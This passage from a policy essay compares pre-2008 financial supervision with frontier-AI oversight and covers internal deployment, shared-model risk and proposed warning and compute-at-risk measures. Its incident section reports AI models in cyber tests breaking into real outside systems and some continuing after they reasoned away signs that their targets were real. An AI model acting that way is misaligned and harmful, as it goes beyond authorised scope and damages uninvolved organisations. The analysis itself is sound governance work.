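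In his letter, Bailey called on governments to prioritise support for the safe release and deployment of advanced models, because many countries had no safeguards for this. This is good advice, but he was writing to finance ministers and central bankers, who in most countries do not supervise AI developers. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said only that it was considering what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". It has no authority over developers, and its members have no authority over a model until a financial firm uses it.

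### Four break-ins during safety tests

Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 show how these responsibilities worked in practice. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

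In each test, the model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Irregular, a contractor, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In the most serious of the first three incidents, a model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that a model published online ran on 15 outside systems. Some models continued after seeing signs that their targets were real, while the newest one stopped on its own.

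In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the models behave as intended. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for reasoning away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this less flattering account. But no authority was responsible for establishing the cause, and the outside review that Anthropic arranged with the research organisation METR depended on an agreement between the two.

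**The developer.** Anthropic is based in California, so SB 53 was the most obvious law to apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law probably did not require a report of the OpenAI break-in. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

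A California official told legislators in August that the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site reports that the law did not cover Anthropic's incidents either. Those fit the definition even less well, because the models went through an open connection and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not make deception a condition of reporting, because officials often need a report to judge whether a model was deceptive. The emergency services office replied that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for a stolen laptop, but a model that breaks into strangers' systems is close to what the law's drafters were worried about.

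California's attorney general has wider powers than SB 53 gives him. He opened an investigation into the OpenAI break-in and said his staff were "looking very closely" at both companies (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

The AI Office could also have claimed jurisdiction, because Anthropic sells its models in Europe and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But the first three incidents came to light a few days before the AI Office could enforce that duty. The Act also exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exemption covers a simulated test that reached the real world by accident.

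No AI regulator had clear authority over Irregular, the contractor. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, and the AI Act's rules for models apply to companies that put them on the market. Irregular did neither. It was accountable to Anthropic under their contract, and perhaps to the victims through an ordinary lawsuit.

Anthropic did not say whose data centres the tests ran on. Cloud security rules would have helped little anyway, because they cover failures and intrusions in the provider's own service, and here the service did what its customer had set it up to do. The online library where the model published its harmful software automatically removed it after about an hour. That was the only outside safeguard known to have worked, and no regulator had required it.

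Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. If the database held personal information, privacy law may have required its owner to report the breach. The clearest legal duty to tell an authority could therefore have fallen on a victim that did not know it had been attacked. Police can investigate unauthorised access to a computer, but it is usually a crime only if somebody intended it, and apparently nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intended these break-ins. Anthropic wrote that it had told Irregular, the affected organisations and the operators of the software library, but did not mention telling a regulator.

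The break-ins happened during testing, so there was no deployer and therefore no role for the industry regulators, who have some of the clearest powers to order a halt.

Government testers had a similar accident. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time. Public bodies can evidently make mistakes with dangerous tests too, and no regulator supervised either AISI's tests or Irregular's.

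Anthropic itself halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and paused outside testing of unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to accept new conditions. By default, tests must run without internet access, and testers must check this before each evaluation. They must also tell the model exactly which systems it may attack, and monitor it in real time so that they can end a run that goes too far. The rules are sensible, and a regulator might have written similar ones. Anthropic decided for itself when the conditions were good enough to resume testing, which it had done by the end of August.

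## Which of these failures could recur with frontier AI

Two weaknesses of American financial supervision before 2008 already exist in AI oversight. Some of it depends on a company's consent, and many agencies each look at only one use of a model that thousands of organisations share. The evidence for other parallels is weaker or mixed. Finance is also a poor guide in some ways, mainly because a model can do widespread harm without any company failing or missing a payment.

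| Before 2008 | Possible counterpart in AI | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lending moved into conduits and other shadow banks | Developers use powerful models only inside the company | Strong that it happens, none that the aim is to avoid rules |
| The OTS supervised AIG in order to protect a small thrift | An industry regulator oversees one use of a shared model | Strong |
| Lenders chose their charter | Developers choose where to operate, or federal law displaces state law | Weak so far |
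| The SEC supervised investment banks by consent | Developers sign accords and volunteer for tests | Strong |
| Nobody added up what firms stood to lose if Lehman failed | Nobody adds up who depends on the same models and clouds | Strong on dependence, mixed on the harm it causes |

### Models that stay inside the developer

The closest parallel to a conduit is a model that only the developer's own staff use, because many AI rules take full effect only when a model goes on the market. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found gaps in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in the US Congress. The congressional bill had no way to enforce its rules on a model that never left the company. SB 53 covers internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Developers send California quarterly summaries of the risks without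 the underlying test results, and no independent party checks the summaries. If staff gave a model access to the company's training systems the day after a summary went in, the state might not hear about it for three months.

Internal models can be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper explain that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that some internal systems can change the company's code or start training runs. A flaw in such a model could affect the next model before anyone outside the company sees either.

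The gap is less clear in Europe. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, unless they are built and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a 2025 study, sets out arguments for applying the law to internal models. But Kwon and Casper note that developers must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market.

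Banks set up conduits largely to hold less capital. Developers have more innocent reasons to use models internally. They have to build and test a model before they can sell it, and it can speed up their research in the meantime. There is no good evidence that any developer has held back a model to avoid a rule, though stricter rules on release could create that motive. Internal models are also harder for outsiders to observe than conduits were. Economists could reconstruct the conduit market from rating agency reports, but nobody outside a developer can do this for its internal models.

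### Industry regulators and shared models

On 13 July 2026, British financial regulators began overseeing the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says this oversight covers only the important services they provide to finance, "not firms' wider operations". If a flawed model runs in the same data centre for a bank and a hospital, the Bank of England can ask the cloud provider about the bank's service, but the hospital's service is outside its remit.

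Parliament's Treasury Committee thinks the government may need to designate specific AI companies too, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). Doing so would bring financial regulators closer to the source of a flaw, but their duty would still be to protect the financial system.

An industry regulator has less access than the OTS did, because the OTS could examine AIG's swap unit, while a bank supervisor usually cannot examine a model's developer at all. PayTechLaw's *AI in the Financial Sector*, a summary of research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, says that risks often arise when a developer trains a model or obtains data, stages at which financial supervisors cannot directly intervene. On the other hand, European regulators relied on the OTS to supervise the whole of AIG, whereas nobody is likely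 to assume that a bank examiner supervises Anthropic.

Regulating AI industry by industry has serious defenders. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. Most OECD countries also think their existing rules are enough for AI in finance, because a bank must control its risks and its suppliers whatever technology it uses. This argument is good when the danger depends on how the AI is used. A model that invents facts is more dangerous in a hospital than in a marketing department, and a health regulator is well placed to judge the danger in a hospital. Existing agencies can also act without waiting for a new law.

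But an agency might fail to use its powers even within its own industry. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that American banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, from their guidance. State attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. A flaw in a shared model is a harder problem for this approach, because each regulator would see it as a separate fault at a separate firm.

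### Choosing a jurisdiction

AI developers can choose where to operate and sell, although they have no charter to exchange. Paech warns in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that differences between the rules in Brussels, Washington and the American states could encourage regulator shopping and, at worst, a race to the bottom.

There is little sign of developers moving to escape a rule. Moving would not help much against Europe's AI Act, which applies to anyone who offers a model there, so a developer would also have to give up the European market to avoid it. Paech wants governments to use this leverage deliberately, by attaching conditions to market access.

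A more realistic worry in the United States is that the federal government will override state law. When the OCC exempted national banks from state lending laws in 2004, those banks made riskier loans in states that had strict laws. The Trump administration has challenged state AI laws, but SB 53 remains in force. If Congress overrode such laws without adding duties of its own, the result could be worse than in mortgage lending, because national banks still had federal examiners, while frontier developers would have almost no binding American rules written for them.

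The OTS also depended on fees from firms that could leave. Governments pay for the EU's AI Office and for the American and British testing institutes, so none of them would lose its budget if a developer left. But the two institutes depend on developers for access to models, which could make them reluctant to offend a company. Nobody has shown that this has affected their findings.

### Promises that companies can change

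The White House accord of September 2026 resembles the SEC's programme for investment banks but is weaker. The SEC could at least inspect the banks' parent companies, while companies that signed the accord choose their own auditors and face no penalty for missing a deadline.

Developers have already rewritten some of their own promises. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that Anthropic's early safety policies committed it to pause or halt in some circumstances. A new version in February 2026 replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A company may have good reasons to revise a policy it wrote in 2023, but a regulator could not have relied on the original commitments.

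American companies had made an earlier set of voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. A month later, INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* argued that self-regulation was necessary but not enough, because even good risk management at each firm may miss a risk to the whole system. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) similarly thinks that self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that set rules for their own members, could play a narrow role in AI but could not replace public oversight.

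The accord did avoid one of the SEC's mistakes. The SEC relaxed a legally enforceable capital rule to win the investment banks' consent, whereas the federal government had no comparable rule on AI developers that it could relax. The accord would become harmful if Congress treated it as a reason not to legislate.

*FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) compares AI with the financial industry of the 1930s, which was also largely unregulated. For American developers, this is arguably a closer match than the industry before 2008, because no federal agency is responsible for supervising frontier developers. The investment banks' broker-dealers did have a statutory supervisor, though its job was too narrow.

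### Many users, few suppliers

Before Lehman failed, each firm that dealt with it knew its own exposure, but nobody knew the total exposure across firms. AI has a similar problem. A bank, a hospital and a law firm may each know which model they use, but no authority has a full list of the organizations that depend on each model.

The market is concentrated. In *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, Mendonca and Baily (2026) cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88 percent of the market for language models sold to businesses. European Central Bank research in November 2026 found that financial firms using the same technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, the researchers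 called for better data on who uses AI and stronger oversight of critical providers.

Using several suppliers may help less than it seems to. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. The remainders tended to be more alike between more capable models. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect on how alike they were.

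This matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel out and shared ones do not. If σ² is the variance of one model's leftover choices, ρ is the average correlation between models and N is the number of models, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. In the experiment σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. Ten such models would therefore have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent.

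The researchers then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With neutral commentary, prices stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. But when every model repeatedly read that the estimate of true value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors in all-model markets rose to five to seven times the baseline.

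This shows how a shared mistake could move a market, but not how likely one is. All the language models in each market were copies of the same model and read the same misleading comments, so the setup nearly guaranteed a common error. The finding about capability also rests on only seven models. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found that language models made varied, unpredictable choices and were less prone to bank-run behaviour than a simpler kind of learning algorithm. The Bank of England said in April 2026 that it would test whether AI systems might sell together in a crisis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

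### Harm without a default

In 2008, trouble spread when a borrower could not pay or a lender wanted its money back, but AI can fail in other ways. *The Innovation Tax*, a 2026 paper on American banks, describes how banks that use similar AI systems could make the same bad decisions at the same time, even if they owe each other nothing. Similarly, if 1,000 companies use a model that attackers can trick into revealing passwords, the attackers could rob all of them while the developer stays profitable and every customer stays solvent. A limit on how much one company may owe another would not prevent this.

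Some AI harm can occur without many users. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, before any customer was involved. Other risks are ordinary financial ones, such as cloud providers' large investments in the developers that rent their computers.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish four sources of systemic risk from AI:

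- One widely used model fails.
- Several similar models fail together.
- A model built into a large platform spreads harm, as when Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on X.
- A model becomes part of an institution such as a police force and distorts its decisions.

The first two have fairly close parallels in finance, but the others do not. Hacker and colleagues also think the AI Act relies too much on how much computing power was used to train a model. A small model built into a power grid could matter more than a large one that few people use.

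A shared flaw in AI systems can be easier to correct than a bad debt. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once, whereas a bank could not recall its mortgages. The developer can't do this for copies that people have downloaded. Correcting a model also wouldn't necessarily fix its distilled models, which are smaller models trained on its outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, a 2026 study of distilled models, warns that they can inherit the larger model's exploitable defects.

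### No capital and no lender of last resort

A bank's capital absorbs its losses, but AI has no real equivalent. A developer can set money aside to compensate victims, but money cannot undo a cyberattack or a wrong diagnosis. Finance also had a lender of last resort, the Fed, which rescued AIG. Mehta points out that nobody could mount a comparable rescue if a misaligned AI system spread, so preventive measures matter more.

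Governments would also have less time to respond to an AI crisis. INSEAD Knowledge notes that international rules require large banks to be able to survive a crisis for 30 days, which gives governments time to coordinate, but suggests that a serious AI emergency would need a response within a day. Regulators also have no past AI crisis from which to estimate likely losses.

Mehta adds that AI has no market in which trading partners continually reassess how risky a developer is. The lack of such a market may matter less than it seems, since the sophisticated banks that bought AIG's swaps did little to discipline AIG until it was too late.

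Another difference, according to Paech, is that financial supervisors could at least agree on stability as a goal. Regulators of digital technology have to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and governments disagree about which should come first. Governments might agree more easily on preventing catastrophes, but that would cover only part of what these regulators do.

AI regulators have the advantage of fewer companies to oversee. American agencies supervised more than 8,000 banks and thrifts before the crisis, while only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. A single body could in principle know all of them well. But regulators may fail to monitor even a small group. In 1994 just 15 dealers did much of the American business in private derivatives, yet regulators declined to build a central record of their exposures. Also, no single country has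 authority over every frontier developer.

### Doubts about the comparison

Some scholars doubt that systemic risk transfers well to AI as a concept. Hacker and colleagues review critics who think the AI Act uses it more as a precaution under uncertainty than to address known threats to the stability of a clearly defined "AI system". Others worry about "risk theatre", in which companies write impressive assessments while nobody settles which risks count.

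The concern about everyone using the same model has critics too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) warns against a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop makes total failure more likely. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the common claim that applicants are more likely to be wrongly rejected by every employer if all employers use the same algorithm. Their argument concerns decisions about individuals, so it does not answer the worry that one security flaw could affect every user at once. But it is a good reason to ask for separate evidence about each kind of harm.

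These criticisms apply most strongly to copying financial rules directly. The comparison can still be useful where AI and finance differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, found that differences between those two fields sometimes made a comparison more informative. One difference from finance is that AI has no lender of last resort, which is a reason to put more effort into prevention than banking supervisors did.

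### Mehta's warning system and compute at risk

Mehta, a researcher at the MATS programme in Berkeley, has proposed the most detailed adaptation of financial rules. The proposal covers models that developers use internally and has two parts.

The first part is a reporting channel. Developers, outside testers and independent researchers would tell a government coordinator about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists with a prepared plan, such as cutting off the model's network access. It would also look for patterns that individual companies might miss, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two developers' models in the same month.

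The second part sets stricter controls for riskier models, much as banks need more capital for riskier assets. Its main measure is "effective compute-at-risk":

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. In Mehta's illustrative example, a developer trains an internal research assistant with 3 × 10^26 calculations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, so its compute at risk is 3.15 × 10^25. On those scores, it would fall below the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. But because the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, the coordinator uses the top of the plausible range for each score, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the compute at risk to about 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the model in the strictest tier.

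Two other measures cover how thoroughly people have tested the model and how reliably it behaves under pressure. The example's figures for both are also illustrative.

| Measure | Model's result | Requirement in the strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of expert testing, weighted for testers' independence and access | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Reliability of safe behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

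The testers spent 1,680 hours on the model, but 1,200 of those were by the developer's own staff, whose hours count for much less. The developer would have to isolate the model further, stop it from writing to the company's software systems until an audit, and arrange more independent testing. The developer could not give the model more users or tools in the meantime.

The formula is useful because it makes a developer state its assumptions, but relative scores are a strange choice for detecting an industry-wide build-up, because the autonomy scores would all stay the same if every developer doubled its models' autonomy. The reach score can also be wrong. For example, Anthropic believed its models had no internet access during the tests in which they broke into outside systems. Mehta would partly deal with this by giving every highly capable model a minimum reach score.

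Mehta expects developers to game the measures, as banks did with their own risk models. International bank regulators responded by setting a floor. If the standard method gives $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a bank's own models cannot bring the total below $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits for the same purpose. He also acknowledges that the ratios could give false assurance, and wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them. AIG's model of its swaps gave this kind of false assurance.

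The system would close the gap in authority over internal models and give one body a duty to look across the industry if Congress made it compulsory. But Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, which would share the main weakness of the SEC's programme until Congress acted. The system could help with the problem of unused powers, because the coordinator would have to explain publicly how it responded when capabilities rose quickly. However, the coordinator would still make the final decision, so a reluctant one could do little as long as it explained why.

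### What the OECD paper would change

*Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD by Paech and Cohen, draws on case studies from the 2008 crisis and from digital finance. In his own summary, Paech says governments should require reports before a crisis, because regulators cannot act on a risk they cannot see. He wants regulators to be able to act on a forecast of harm, and to treat activities that carry the same risk alike, whatever their legal form. He also wants governments to prepare emergency plans, and contrasts the improvised handling of Lehman with the more orderly response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

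Regulators could close some gaps in authority without a new statute by treating similar risks alike. New York's insurance department might have used this principle to regulate credit default swaps in 2000. But this approach only helps if an agency already has a power it can interpret broadly enough to cover the risk, and no federal agency has such a power over American AI developers. It would work better in Europe, where the AI Office could apply it to internal models.

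The most useful lesson from Paech and Cohen may be their conclusion that governing digital technology will need resources on the scale of the reforms after 2008. This bears directly on unused powers, because the SEC's programme for investment banks had very few staff, and so did the AI Office's evaluation unit when enforcement began. More staff would not guarantee firm action, but an agency with too few may be unable to check what companies tell it. Resources would help less with narrow duties, since a well-funded agency can still be responsible for the wrong thing.

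### Designation, spare capacity and stress tests

Mendonca, a former economic adviser to California's governor, and Baily, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, accept that no tool introduced after the crisis "translates directly to AI". They propose three adaptations. Regulators would identify the AI developers, cloud platforms and chip makers on which the financial system depends. They would require those companies to show that they had backups and that customers could switch to another supplier, and would limit how much financial firms relied on any one of them. They would also test whether financial firms could cope with events such as the failure of a major cloud provider.

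These ideas apply well to outages. If a bank's main model stops working and a second one can take over within an hour, customers may hardly notice. A backup helps much less if it has the same flaw, which is why the work by Ross and colleagues is relevant. Stress tests should therefore include a case in which several models keep running but make the same mistake.

Within finance, designation would give regulators authority over suppliers they cannot now oversee, and regulators would start to add up exposures that nobody has counted. It would also replace some voluntary cooperation with legal duties. But Mendonca and Baily would choose companies by their importance to the financial system, so the supervisor would again have a narrow duty. If most hospitals but few banks used a company's model, that company might never be designated.
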